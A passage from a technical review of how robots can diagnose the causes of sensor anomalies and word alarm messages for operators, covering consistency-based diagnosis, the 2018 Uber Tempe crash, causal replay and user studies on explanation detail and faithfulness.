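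For the servers with 19 variables, experts labeled the most anomalous variables in each incident. A variable can be very anomalous because it reacted to a fault elsewhere, so a method could score well by listing symptoms rather than causes. The test of AWARE's decoder avoided this problem because the slow motor was known in each run. However, the decoder had trained on simulated motor changes, whereas the attribution methods need no examples of faults.

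Robot data with known faults exist, but their labels usually identify a component rather than a variable. In *Transformer-Based Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots*, Villaboni, Bazzani and colleagues used recordings of a small fixed-wing aircraft, including 23 flights in which the engine failed completely. Their score is an average of squared errors, so it can be divided directly among the variables. They also compared their neural network's attention weights in normal and engine-failure flights. Ground speed stood out, appearing in 147 of the patterns typical of engine failure and 86 of those typical of normal flight.

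An aircraft slows down when its engine fails, so the result makes sense, but it describes a group of flights rather than a single alarm. Villaboni and colleagues could not score it as right or wrong the way the server rankings were scored, because the label is "engine failure" and no variable is called "engine". A technician who read only "ground speed" might check the airspeed sensor or the wind before the engine.

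## From the variables that deviated to the cause

Suppose the corridor robot receives a command to drive at 1.0 m/s. Both wheel counters measure 1.0 m/s, but the speed that the robot calculates from successive laser scans is 0.8 m/s. Only the laser speed deviates from the prediction, so any of the attribution methods would rank it first. That is a correct account of the score, but at least three causes fit it:

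- Dirt covers part of the scanner's window and returns the same short distances in every scan. Those points seem to travel along with the robot, so the calculation underestimates its speed.
- Both wheels are worn and slip, so the robot really moves at 0.8 m/s.
- The wheels are sound, but they slip because the floor is wet.

Each cause needs a different remedy, and if the wheels are slipping, the laser heads the list although its reading is correct.

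The cause can also occur earlier than the readings that reveal it. In *What went wrong?*, Altan and Sariel (2020) describe a robot that places one block off-centre on another and then adds a third, at which point the tower collapses. The collapse sets off the alarm, but the cause is the block that the robot misplaced two steps earlier. They trained a neural network to choose between three causes: somebody moved the object, somebody took it away, or the robot built an unstable tower. They report a classification rate of 0.94 on a Baxter robot. Because the network always picks the likeliest of these three causes, it would attribute even a broken gripper to one of them. In *Anomaly Detection and Classification to enable Self-Explainability of Autonomous Systems*, Ziesche, Klös and Glesner group anomalies with similar causes, only to narrow a later search for the cause.

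### The smallest set of faults

Consistency-based diagnosis needs no examples of faults. It starts from a model of how each component behaves when it works, then searches for components whose failure would remove every contradiction between the model and the observations. Raymond Reiter formalized the method in general logical terms in 1987.

While the corridor robot drives straight, its two wheel counters and its laser should all give the same speed. The robot can compare the three speeds in pairs.

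| Comparison | Speeds (m/s) | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left counter and right counter | 1.0 and 1.0 | Agree | Nothing certain, because both could be wrong by the same amount |
| Left counter and laser | 1.0 and 0.8 | Disagree | At least one of them is wrong |
| Right counter and laser | 1.0 and 0.8 | Disagree | At least one of them is wrong |

A diagnosis must contain at least one sensor from every pair that disagrees. The laser alone meets this condition, and so do the two counters together. Reiter's method keeps both of these sets because every sensor in them is needed to meet the condition. It drops "left counter and laser" because the laser alone accounts for every disagreement.

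Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, go further and pick the set with the fewest faults. With $f_i = 1$ if component $i$ is faulty and 0 if it is not, the simplest version of their problem is

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i f_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{components in test } t} f_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every failed test } t$$

Here the answer is the laser, which is a sensible guess if faults are rare and independent. If each sensor is faulty 1% of the time, the probability that only the laser is faulty is $0.01 \times 0.99^2$, or 0.98%. The probability that only the two counters are faulty is 0.01%, which is 99 times smaller.

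The guess is much weaker when one event can affect several sensors. Antonante and colleagues mention that two image classifiers trained on similar data can give the same wrong label and so pass a comparison. Their probabilistic version learns from data how often each test detects a fault or raises a false alarm, then looks for the most likely combination of faults. But the test model they recommend treats each fault as a separate chance of detection. If a test detects each fault 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the model gives it a 10% chance of passing when one sensor is faulty and only a 1% chance when both are. This drop is wrong for two sensors that fail in the same way, because they are more likely to agree than a faulty sensor and a working one.

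The 2022 paper applied these methods in a simulator to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Eighteen tests compared the obstacles reported by the laser scanner, the camera, the radar and the module that combines them. Some of the methods identified faults more accurately than common baselines, typically in under five milliseconds. The names of the faults can still be misleading. The test for missed obstacles only counts obstacles, so if the camera missed a pedestrian and reported a nonexistent dustbin elsewhere, the count would be right. The test for wrong positions would probably fail instead, and the engineer would read "obstacle in the wrong place" when the camera had missed a pedestrian.

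Suppose the real cause in the corridor is the wet floor. The counters still count wheel turns correctly, but those turns no longer measure the robot's speed. The method reports a faulty laser, and an operator who believes it might tell the robot to ignore its only correct speed reading. Antonante and colleagues assume that the designer knows the possible failures, but suggest that a generic "unknown" failure can be added to any component. This would cover an unfamiliar defect in the laser, but on the wet floor it would produce the message "unknown fault in the laser", which is still wrong because the floor is not a component.

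An engineer can fix this by listing "the wheels grip the floor" as if it were a component. Both comparisons that disagree depend on it, but the comparison between the counters does not, provided that both wheels slip equally. The method then finds two single-fault explanations, a laser fault and a loss of grip, with no basis for preferring either. This result is less specific than "laser fault" but correct. A camera that timed the robot between two markers on the wall could show which explanation is right.

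### How many faults a robot can tell apart

An engineer can work out in advance how many simultaneous faults a set of tests can identify. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, took the result from research on computers with several processors, which has studied the problem since the late 1960s. A system is $t$-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty component, as long as no more than $t$ are faulty. For $n$ components that test one another, this is true exactly when

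1. $n \ge 2t + 1$, so the healthy components outnumber the faulty ones;
2. at least $t$ others test each component;
3. for every whole number $p$ from 0 to $t-1$, any group of $n - 2t + p$ components tests more than $p$ components outside the group.

Three sensors that all check one another can identify one fault. Identifying two simultaneous faults requires at least five sensors, and identifying three requires at least seven.

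The number of faults that can be identified depends on which components test each other, as well as on the number of sensors. The 2020 paper gives the example of five processors in a ring, each of which tests the next. Five processors would be enough to identify two faults, but only one other processor tests each, so the ring can identify only one. Suppose processors 1 and 2 are both faulty and processor 5 reports processor 1. A faulty processor's test can give any result, so processor 1 may pass processor 2, and processor 2 may pass processor 3. The results are then the same as if only processor 1 had failed, so a technician would replace processor 1 and leave processor 2 in place.

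Each wrong component counts as a separate fault in the theorem, even when one event made several of them wrong. Both wheel counters are wrong as measures of the robot's speed on a wet floor, so one puddle counts as two faults, which is more than three sensors can tolerate.

The theorem also assumes that a healthy component never gives a wrong test result. Real tests do, so the 2022 paper adds a bound on the average number of mistakes. With $N$ possible failures and $m$ labelled samples, it holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ that

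$$\text{expected mistakes} \le \text{average mistakes in the samples} + N\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The simulated driving system had 16 possible failures. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the bound's last term is about 0.69, so a monitor that averaged 0.2 mistakes in the samples could average up to 0.89 in use. The bound holds only if the samples are independent and come from the same conditions as later driving, so it does not cover driving on a wet floor if no samples were recorded on one.

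### Conflicting subsystems and the 2018 Uber crash

Pass-or-fail tests give an operator no reasons. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes an architecture in which every part of a vehicle has to justify its output. It works in three stages:

1. A program translates the output of each subsystem, such as vision, laser scanner or driving controls, into simple statements like "the object is moving".
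2. A monitor for each subsystem checks these statements against commonsense rules. It returns a judgement, reasonable or unreasonable, together with the supporting reasons.
3. If the subsystems conflict, a synthesizer tests their reasons against a ranked list of priorities and gives less weight to a subsystem whose output violates them.

The priorities are passenger safety, the passengers' feeling of safety, their comfort, and efficiency, in that order. Gilpin implemented only passenger safety. The synthesizer arranges the reasons in an argument tree, which in simplified form looks like this:

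- The passenger is safe if both of these hold:
  - The vehicle keeps the same velocity from one state to the next.
  - No object is a threat, which means that each object is either
    - not moving,
    - not near the vehicle, or
    - not large.

An operator can follow the branches to see which statement decided the result, or change a statement and see whether the result changes. For example, if a large van is moving close to the vehicle, the tree's result is that the passenger is not safe. Changing "near" to "not near" reverses the result, but changing "van" to "lorry" does not, so the operator learns that the result depended on the distance rather than the type of vehicle.

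Gilpin's main example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90 under computer control, struck and killed a pedestrian. Gilpin quotes the preliminary report of the official investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB):

- About 6 seconds before impact, the radar and laser scanner first registered the pedestrian. The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour.
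- As the two converged, the software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its expectations of where the pedestrian would go varied too.
- At 1.3 seconds before impact, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard.
- According to Uber, emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour. The company relied on the human safety driver to step in, but the system was not designed to alert the driver.

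These figures are preliminary and could change in the agency's final report. At a constant 43 miles per hour, the car was about 115 metres away when its sensors first registered the pedestrian, and about 25 metres away when the software called for braking.

In Gilpin's architecture, the vision monitor would flag the labels as unreasonable, because one place cannot hold three different objects. The synthesizer would then give less weight to the labels but keep the detection, since something was certainly there. The tree can classify the object as a threat without identifying it as a bicycle or a vehicle.

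Gilpin recreated the crash in a simulator and checked that the system could detect and explain the inconsistency. The thesis describes the architecture as the minimum needed to explain this crash and the errors inserted in a second test. The simulation therefore shows that the subsystems' outputs contained enough information for an explanation, but not that engineers would have written the right rules before the crash. Gilpin reports that the synthesizer made failure detection more robust in the second test, which used existing driving data with added errors.

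The rules have gaps. An object counts as a threat only if it is moving, so if a large crate stood still in the vehicle's path, the tree would classify the passenger as safe as long as the vehicle kept its speed. The priorities also cover only passengers, although the person who died in Tempe was outside the car.

Several contributing causes in Tempe were outside the tree. Emergency braking was off, the system gave the driver no alert, and the driver was not paying attention. Antonante and colleagues also cite the NTSB's statement that an "inadequate safety culture" contributed to the collision. None of this appears in the output of the vision system or the laser scanner. The architecture would flag the conflicting labels. An engineer who corrected only the labels would still have a car that could not brake hard for a pedestrian.

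### Replaying the event under different causes

Another way to test a suspected cause is to simulate it and see whether it produces the same readings. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2024), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, describe this for a robot that follows a person while carrying an object on a tray. The robot hits a bump that it had not seen, and the object falls. A simulator inside the robot has been predicting its sensor readings all along, without the bump, so the real readings now differ from the predictions. The robot then looks for the cause:

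1. It converts the data about the anomaly into a formal description.
2. It collects possible causes from stored knowledge or a language model.
3. It turns each one into a starting state for the simulator.
4. It replays the event from each starting state, trying different values for details such as the bump's height and position.
5. It compares the simulated readings with the recorded ones and checks that their timing roughly matches.
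6. It selects the best candidate, adds it to its knowledge and can put it into words for the person.

Suppose the robot's front and rear wheels are 0.5 m apart and it was driving at 1 m/s. Its motion sensor recorded the front rising by about 6 degrees, and the rear rising half a second later.

| Candidate cause | Simulated tilt | Simulated delay before the rear rises | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
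| Bump 2 cm high | 2° | 0.5 s | No, the tilt is too small |
| Bump 5 cm high | 6° | 0.5 s | Yes |
| Bump 8 cm high | 9° | 0.5 s | No, the tilt is too large |
| Somebody knocked the tray | None | – | No, the robot itself did tilt |

A match shows only that a cause could have produced the readings. A thick cable across the floor would lift the wheels in the same way as a bump. The robot should avoid that spot either way, but a technician told to expect a bump would look for a damaged floor instead of a loose cable.

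If the list contained only knocks to the tray, no replay would reproduce the tilt. The robot could then report that none of its candidates fits, which a classifier that always picks the most likely cause cannot do. But the robot needs a minimum standard for a match, because one candidate will always fit best, even when all of them fit poorly. A candidate with many adjustable details could also match an event it didn't cause. If the simulator could freely vary the force, direction and timing of several pushes, it could probably imitate a bump.

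Marfil and colleagues call the example an imagined scenario and do not test it. On a real robot, the result would depend heavily on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator got the friction between the object and the tray wrong, the simulated object might stay in place when the real one slid off, and the true cause might be rejected.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, simulated tasks such as stacking cubes in advance, rather than after a failure. From the results they learned a causal Bayesian network, which links conditions before an action to its outcome. The network worked on several real robots without retraining. To explain a failure, the robot compares the conditions with the closest ones that would have led to success. It might report that the cube would have stayed up if the gripper had been further to the left. If the cube was greasy but the network has no variable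 for friction, the explanation will still be based on position or another condition in the network.

A vision-language model can suggest causes that nobody has listed. In *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026), such a model receives an image and a description of how the robot drifted off its path. It names objects that could have caused the drift, such as "fan", and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The system then locates the object in the image. The model can name any visible object, but the prompt rules out many other causes because it states that a disturbance in the environment made the robot drift and requests physical objects with a visible link to the drift. If a worn wheel caused the drift, the model could name a harmless fan in view. Replaying the event could expose this mistake, because a fan pushes the robot only while the robot is nearby, whereas a worn wheel pulls it to one side along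 the whole corridor.

### Checking the designers' assumptions

Every robot's software relies on assumptions, for example, that the camera has little noise and that the robot moves straight when told to. In *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot*, Cao, Crandall and colleagues wrote a small program to check each assumption. The robot uses which assumptions still hold to estimate how well it can do its task, and this kind of estimate is called proficiency self-assessment.

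At each time step $t$, the checkers produce a list of results $v(t)$, and the method smooths them over time:

$$f(t) = 0.3\, f(t-1) + 0.7\, v(t)$$

If 1 stands for a violated assumption, one violation raises the assumption's value from 0 to 0.7, and a second in a row raises it to 0.91. A detector trained only on normal runs then measures how far the whole list of values lies from its usual range. It needs all the checkers together because some assumptions fail even in normal runs. For example, the assumption that the robot always gets closer to its goal fails whenever the robot has to go around an obstacle.

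The detectors distinguished normal from abnormal conditions with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97 in a simulated maze and 0.89 to 0.93 on a real arm that arranged blocks. Cao and colleagues tuned each detector's settings and reported only the best score, so results on a new robot may be lower.

The detector outputs a single distance, but the checkers' results are also available, so an alarm can list the assumptions that no longer hold. This list can be long. In the maze, adding noise to the camera often violated eleven of more than twenty assumptions. The eleven include symptoms as well as the cause, so the operator still has to tell them apart, as with a list of deviating variables.

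A large fault can also hide a smaller one. Cao and colleagues measured the difference between two conditions by summing the differences in how often each assumption failed. Camera noise differed from normal running by 5.51, but camera noise combined with a pull to one side differed from camera noise alone by only 0.80. The pull still slowed the robot. The average time to finish the maze was 96 seconds in normal conditions, 254 with camera noise, and 300 with both faults. A robot with the wrong speed needed only 105 seconds, so an operator could reasonably let it finish but stop a robot with a noisy camera.

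To identify the type of fault, Cao and colleagues compared a new run with one stored example of each of three abnormal conditions. When they added camera noise, the run generally moved closer to the two examples that involved noise, but not to the one with a wrong speed. They describe these results as preliminary. A new type of fault would still be nearest to one of the stored examples, so the robot would need a maximum distance beyond which it reports an unknown type.

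A checker's name can be as misleading as the name of a latent variable. The camera-noise checker measures how much the map of obstacles has changed over the last few images. Somebody walking through the scene would also change the map, and the alarm might then report a noisy camera. A condition that affects none of the checkers raises no alarm.

On the wet floor, a checker that compares the laser speed with the commanded speed would report that the robot no longer moves as fast as expected. This report would be correct and, unlike the smallest set of faults, would not identify the laser as faulty. But the checker would give the same report if the robot were moving at 1.0 m/s and dirt had lowered the laser's estimate to 0.8 m/s. To check for this, the operator could have someone clean the laser's window, then send the robot down the same stretch again. If the laser still gives 0.8 m/s, dirt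 was not the cause. A run on a dry floor would then help distinguish worn wheels from a wet surface.

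## What makes an explanation good for an operator

The operator has to get the corridor robot's speed alarm as a message of one or two sentences. The laser speed was 0.8 m/s instead of the expected 1.0 m/s, and the possible causes were dirt on the scanner window, worn wheels or a wet floor. The operator may be too far away to see any of these.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to one another. It finds that people want to know why one event happened instead of the one they expected, pick one or two causes out of many, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and treat explaining as part of a conversation. An alarm message must meet further requirements because the operator has to act on it, sometimes within seconds.

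### Criteria for an alarm message

A message should accurately report what raised the alarm. "The laser speed raised the alarm" is a good message here, even though it leaves the cause open. "The left wheel is worn" is a bad one, even if the wheel later turns out to be worn, because nothing in the score pointed to the left wheel specifically.

An explanation should also be contrastive, meaning that it says why something happened instead of the expected alternative, which Miller calls the "foil". In his example, a program labels a picture as a spider, and a person asks why it isn't a beetle. The program only needs to answer that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six, even though their eyes and wings also differ. An anomaly detector already has a foil in its own prediction. An alarm that reads "laser speed 0.8 m/s instead of the expected 1.0" saves the operator from having to remember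 what is normal. The operator may have a different foil in mind, though. Someone who wonders why the robot stopped instead of slowing down needs to know the stopping rule, which isn't part of the residual.

A list of several hundred residuals, one for each laser beam, would be faithful and contrastive, but an operator in a hurry couldn't use it. A selective message would be "Laser speed is low. Both wheel counters are normal." It includes the normal readings because they are evidence against weak motors.

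"The window may be dirty or the wheels may be slipping, and the readings fit both" is a better message than "The scanner window is dirty", which hides the uncertainty. Miller's review suggests that "62% dirt" would be less satisfying on its own, because a statistic doesn't explain an event without a cause behind it. Engineers also have to choose the right number, because a share of the anomaly score is not a probability. When the laser speed was stuck and both wheels ran fast, one Shapley method gave the laser 48% of the score, but that doesn't mean the laser had a 48% chance of being faulty. Engineers need to check probabilities against past alarms to make sure that about 60% of the diagnoses marked "60%" turn out to be right.

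The message also has to arrive early enough. A full diagnosis that comes after twenty seconds is a bad message if the robot has kept driving. The robot can immediately send "Stopping. Speed readings disagree. Cause not yet known" and follow with the diagnosis. When a robot arm is about to fail its task, the message has to arrive while the failure can still be prevented.

Last, the message should give the operator something they can do. "Check the robot" doesn't explain where to start. "Keep the robot stopped until someone has cleaned the scanner window, then repeat the same stretch" is much better if somebody is on site. If nobody is, the message should name the technician to call.

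### Where the criteria conflict

A selective message can't also be complete. *Explainable AI* (2017) describes a partial solution from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A contrastive question is only about the difference between two cases, so a person can answer it completely without knowing every cause of either. "The laser speed was 0.2 m/s too low" completely answers why the alarm went off on this stretch and not on the last one. It doesn't explain why the laser speed was low, and for that the operator needs more than one cause.

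Suppose dirt caused 80% of past alarms of this kind, worn wheels 15% and a wet floor 5%. A message that named only dirt would be wrong in the other 20% of cases, and a technician would clean the scanner window unnecessarily and release a robot whose wheels don't grip. A workable rule is to leave out any detail that wouldn't change the operator's next step. The message can initially group worn wheels and a wet floor as "slipping wheels", because the same check distinguishes both from dirt. It could then be "Dirty scanner window or slipping wheels. Clean the window and repeat the stretch. If the speeds still differ, suspect the wheels." Everything else can wait until the operator asks for it, which fits Miller's view of explanation as a conversation.

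A faster explanation is less certain. The crane's decoder, for example, needed about four seconds before its estimates settled. Sending the alarm first and the cause later helps only if the operator doesn't act on their own guess before the cause arrives.

Faithfulness can conflict with simplicity. Some researchers give everyday users "rationales", which justify a machine's behaviour in ordinary language without revealing how it actually reached its decision. Das, Banerjee and Chernova started from this approach in *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020). In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), they pointed out that rationales can't distinguish between errors that look the same from outside, because the rationales come from non-experts' descriptions. For example, a robot arm that stops short of a cup may be unable to reach it or unable to see it. An onlooker's rationale would sound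 sensible in both cases, but the person helping the robot would have to respond differently to each.

### Can people fix the robot?

For the 2020 study, Das and colleagues simulated a robot that carries objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They recruited 45 people online, split them into three groups, and showed everyone three successful runs and then twelve failures. One group got no explanation, and the second got a description of the failed action, such as "could not move its arm to the desired object". The third group also got the context, for example that the object was too far away.

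Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the failed action, as expected, since the messages named it. The more useful result is that people who knew the context chose the right recovery solution significantly more often than those who knew only the failed action. Only the context messages made this choice feel significantly easier than it did with no explanation.

The 2021 study added history, meaning the last action that had succeeded. Its messages for a hidden object show the difference:

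| Explanation | Content of the message |
|---|---|
| Action | The robot could not find the object |
| Action and context | It could not find the object because the object is hidden |
| Action and history | It finished scanning but could not find the object |
| Action, context and history | It finished scanning but could not find the object because the object is hidden |

Das and colleagues analysed 70 of their 80 participants, with 13 to 15 in each of five groups. They excluded the ten who made no mistakes before receiving any explanation, assuming they were not novices. The rest diagnosed six failures without help and then twelve with their group's explanation, and the researchers measured how much they improved.

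With context, people identified the cause and chose a solution better than with no explanation. They also identified the cause better than with the action alone. The evidence for history is weaker, because the study reports a significant gain over no explanation but not over explanations that leave history out. The gain may therefore come from having any message at all. Messages with both context and history helped most clearly with internal faults (such as a robot losing track of its position), which people could not see in the pictures.

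Every scripted message in both studies was true. The studies show that people can use a correct cause when given one, but a robot that has to infer the cause will sometimes be wrong.

### More detail over repeated failures

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had people put household objects on a table for a real Baxter robot to place on a shelf. Over four rounds of four objects, the robot failed by design with nine of the 16. It failed to pick up some objects, to carry others because they were too heavy, and to place others because the lower shelf was out of reach. It then asked the person for help.

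A companion paper, *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), gives the exact wording of the messages. A low-level message gave only the failed action and a short request. A medium-level message added the cause, and a high-level message also added the last successful step. Three groups each heard one level throughout. In a fourth group, the detail fell by one level each round until the robot only shook its head. In the fifth, the detail dropped from high to low after the first round.

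Khanna and colleagues analysed data from 55 people, 11 in each group. The amount of detail made no difference when the robot couldn't pick something up, because people could see the problem and hand the object over. When an object was too heavy, 82% solved the problem in the first round with a low-level message, 55% with a medium one and 97% with a high one. The researchers take the lower rate for the medium message as a sign that extra information can hinder people. They may be right, but only three more people succeeded in the low group than in the medium group, and everybody in the medium group succeeded in later rounds.

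Detail mattered most for the lower shelf. The table shows how many of the 11 people put the object in the right place.

| Group | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 2 | 2 |
| Always medium | 5 | 4 |
| Always high | 8 | 8 |
| Detail falls each round | 2 | 5 |
| Detail drops after round 1 | 4 | 7 |

Many people understood that the robot had failed but still put the object on the upper shelf. The request in the high-level message may have done more to prevent this than the explanation. At the low and medium levels, the robot only asked the person to place the object. At the high level, it asked them to put it "on the shelf location that is out of my reach". Because the study changed the explanation and the request together, it can't show which one helped. A direct request such as "Put the box on the lower shelf" might have worked better than any of these messages.

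Khanna and colleagues conclude that people who start with detailed explanations can later manage about as well with short ones. Their results don't firmly support this. In round 3, 8 of 11 people succeeded with constant detail, compared with 2 and 4 in the groups whose explanations had become less detailed. They also report that one group's performance dropped when its spoken explanations stopped in round 4, but their table shows that group improving from 2 to 5. Larger groups would be needed to settle this.

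People's satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between levels, although their success did. Asking operators whether they like the messages is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

There is still a good reason to vary the message when an alarm repeats. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) staged failures with 41 participants, using a robotic hospital cart that an experimenter secretly controlled. As failures repeated, people became less confused and more frustrated. This suggests that by the third identical alarm an operator mainly needs a lasting fix, although the study did not compare explanations.

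### Putting the detector's variables into words

The safest way to word an alarm is with fixed rules. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, by Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, does this for robotic boats. A program records the vessel, its behaviour, the apparent reason and the time, and a grammar tool turns the record into a sentence. The tool can't add a cause that isn't in the record, but someone has to write the rules.

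A neural network can learn the wording from examples. In the 2021 study by Das and colleagues, the first half of the network summarises the names of objects near the robot as a list of numbers. The second half uses this summary, along with distances, speeds and the status of each action, to produce the explanation one word at a time. After training on 60 simulated kitchen runs, the network produced exactly the right phrase 82% of the time on average in a simulated office. It had difficulty distinguishing "too far away" from "too close to other objects", and a helper given the wrong explanation might push the object in the wrong direction. The 2020 version described a motor fault as normal driving about a fifth of the time.

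The researchers then tested the generated messages on people and analysed data from 41 participants. Participants who received these messages identified the cause significantly better than those who received no explanation. Their improvement in choosing the solution narrowly missed statistical significance. Results for generated and scripted messages did not differ significantly, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers had also used the same office runs to pick the best of ten trained networks. The inputs came from the simulator's record of the robot and its surroundings, so the study tested the generated wording, not an anomaly detector's attributions.

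A large language model can turn almost any record into fluent text without special training. The engineer puts the residuals, the attribution and the list of possible causes into the prompt and asks for a short message. However, the model may fill gaps in the record with plausible details. *SmartBench* (2026) tested language models on anomalies in smart homes, such as devices in unusual states. Most gave a valid reason for fewer than 70% of the anomalies, and they did worse when an anomaly depended on the context. Another language model graded these reasons, so the figures are approximate. MIND's notes on failed runs showed that wording isn't always the weak point.

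Fluent text can also be hard to read. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) presents a chatbot that explains anomalies in computer logs and gives their severity, possible causes and recommended actions. Its messages are written at about a tenth- to twelfth-grade reading level, and its longer reports are harder still. That suits a security analyst at a desk better than an operator standing next to a stopped robot.

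### Guessing the cause from a picture

A vision-language model can write a message without seeing any of the detector's variables. For the corridor alarm, the two kinds of message might look like this:

| | From the detector's variables | From a camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Laser speed 0.8 m/s, wheel speeds 1.0, expected speed 1.0 | Picture of a shiny floor and a bucket |
| Message | "Laser speed is 0.2 m/s below both wheel counters" | "Hazard: wet floor ahead" |
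| What it could overlook | The water | Worn wheels or a dirty scanner |
| Could it appear without an alarm? | No | Yes |

The picture may well show the real cause, a wet floor, and the detector has no variable for water. But the model would describe the same wet floor if a loose cable had caused the alarm. Its message is extra evidence about the surroundings and doesn't explain the alarm. An operator could use both messages if the display shows them separately.

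*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the second kind that ran on a small mobile robot. One model writes a caption for the camera image, and another program marks the regions that stand out. A language model receives the caption and a summary of the marked regions, classifies the scene as a hazard, a conflict or clear, and adds a short description. If the caption omits the hazard, the language model is unlikely to find it.

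The system was right in 114 of 125 trials (91%). The hazards were large printed pictures that filled much of the camera's view, so real ones would probably be harder. In one set of measurements, the message took 6 to 51 seconds to appear, averaging 20, while the test drives lasted only 22 to 25 seconds. When delays were long, the message typically came after the robot had acted. In a survey of 30 people, 73% felt safer with the system on. This is one of the few studies to show people the output of a working system, but it measured how they felt, not whether they made better decisions.

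Giving the model information from the detector can improve its guesses. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) studied image classifiers that estimate how reliable their own answers are. They degraded images of simulated lunar terrain and German speed-limit signs in known ways, by changing the brightness, contrast or saturation or by adding noise or pixelation. Other images contained something unfamiliar, such as an astronaut. A vision-language model was then asked to explain why the classifier's confidence was low.

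With the picture alone, the model identified the correct cause 19% of the time. It found pixelation in over 90% of the pixelated pictures but each other cause in at most 10%, so it may have defaulted to pixelation. Pohland and Tomlin then added a counterfactual, a similar picture that the classifier would have been confident about. They made some of these with the network that measures how familiar a picture is, which tends to reconstruct any picture in a more normal form. With a counterfactual for comparison, the model's accuracy rose to between 29% and 37%, mostly because it identified noise more often.

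Further training on a few thousand examples raised accuracy to nearly 100%, with or without the counterfactual. But the examples covered the same six causes as the test, so the trained model, like the crane's decoder, would probably label a seventh cause as one of those six.

### Testing whether a message is faithful

An engineer can test a message by restoring the variable it names to its expected value and running the detector again. If that variable caused the alarm, the alarm should disappear. The alarm should remain if the engineer instead restores every other variable and leaves the named one alone.

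Suppose dirt affects twenty laser beams, each of which adds 1 to the anomaly score. All other readings together add 2, and the threshold is 10. A message that names only one beam fails the first test, because restoring that beam only lowers the score from 22 to 21. A message that names all twenty passes both tests, because restoring them lowers the score to 2, while restoring everything else leaves it at 20.

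A message can pass the first test and still point to a healthy part. In the earlier example, the left wheel counter was faulty. Correcting its reading lowered the score to 0, but changing the healthy right counter's reading also lowered the score, to 9. Suppose the threshold is 9.2, which normal readings exceed 1% of the time if they follow a bell curve. Either change then clears the alarm, so an engineer who tested only the right wheel would wrongly accept a message that blamed it. The engineer would catch the mistake by running the same test on other variables and comparing the remaining scores.

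Changing a picture can clear the alarm without showing an operator what was wrong. One method that Pohland and Tomlin tried adjusts individual pixels until the classifier's confidence recovers. It succeeded for 80% of the lunar pictures and 98% of the road signs, but the changes were often hard to see and didn't reveal the problem with the original picture. To be useful as an explanation, the change also has to be realistic, such as removing noise or an astronaut from the picture.

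The engineer also has to run the test on the actual detector. Gavriilidis and colleagues explain a boat's controller through a surrogate, a simpler model trained to predict which behaviour the controller will choose. The surrogate was right about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% in a trial with real boats. In one simulated case, the boat had begun its survey, but the surrogate predicted that it was still travelling, so the explanation was false. The Shapley values attributed this prediction to only one variable, although the surrogate had used three. Changing that one variable would show how the surrogate responds, but the boat's real controller might respond quite differently.

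When a language model writes the explanation, the wording needs a separate test. An engineer could replace "laser speed" with "left wheel speed" as the main contributor and keep the rest of the prompt the same. If the message still gives a dirty scanner as the cause, the model is not using the attribution. For a message based on a camera image, the engineer could supply images from moments without an alarm and count how often the model reports the same hazard.

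None of these tests establishes the physical cause. That requires creating a known fault, for example by taping over part of the scanner window, and checking whether the robot reports it.

### When an explanation leads people astray

A wrong explanation can be worse than none. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied this with 1,626 people who judged beer or book reviews, or answered law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI. The study used questions on which the AI and the people were about equally accurate. In earlier studies, which had found that explanations help, the AI was usually much better than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores.

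People with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their results over showing how confident the AI was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so they did better on some questions and worse on others. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the data and found that people lost much of the possible benefit by accepting advice in the wrong cases.

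The same trade-off applies to alarms. Let $a$ be the share of explanations that are correct. Suppose an operator chooses the right response with probability $p_0$ after a bare alarm, $p_r$ after a right explanation and $p_w$ after a wrong one. The explanations improve the operator's decisions on average only if

$$a\,p_r + (1-a)\,p_w > p_0$$

If $p_0$ is 0.6, $p_r$ is 0.9 and $p_w$ is 0.3, more than half of the explanations have to be correct for them to help. At the 88% accuracy of the crane's decoder with cameras only, the operator would respond correctly 83% of the time. At the 31% accuracy of MIND's failure types, the operator would respond correctly 49% of the time, which is worse than with a bare alarm. The three probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured them for robot operators. An operator who always follows the message has $p_r = 1$ and $p_w = 0$, and is as reliable as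 the message. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although releasing a robot with a dirty scanner is worse than cleaning a scanner that is already clean.

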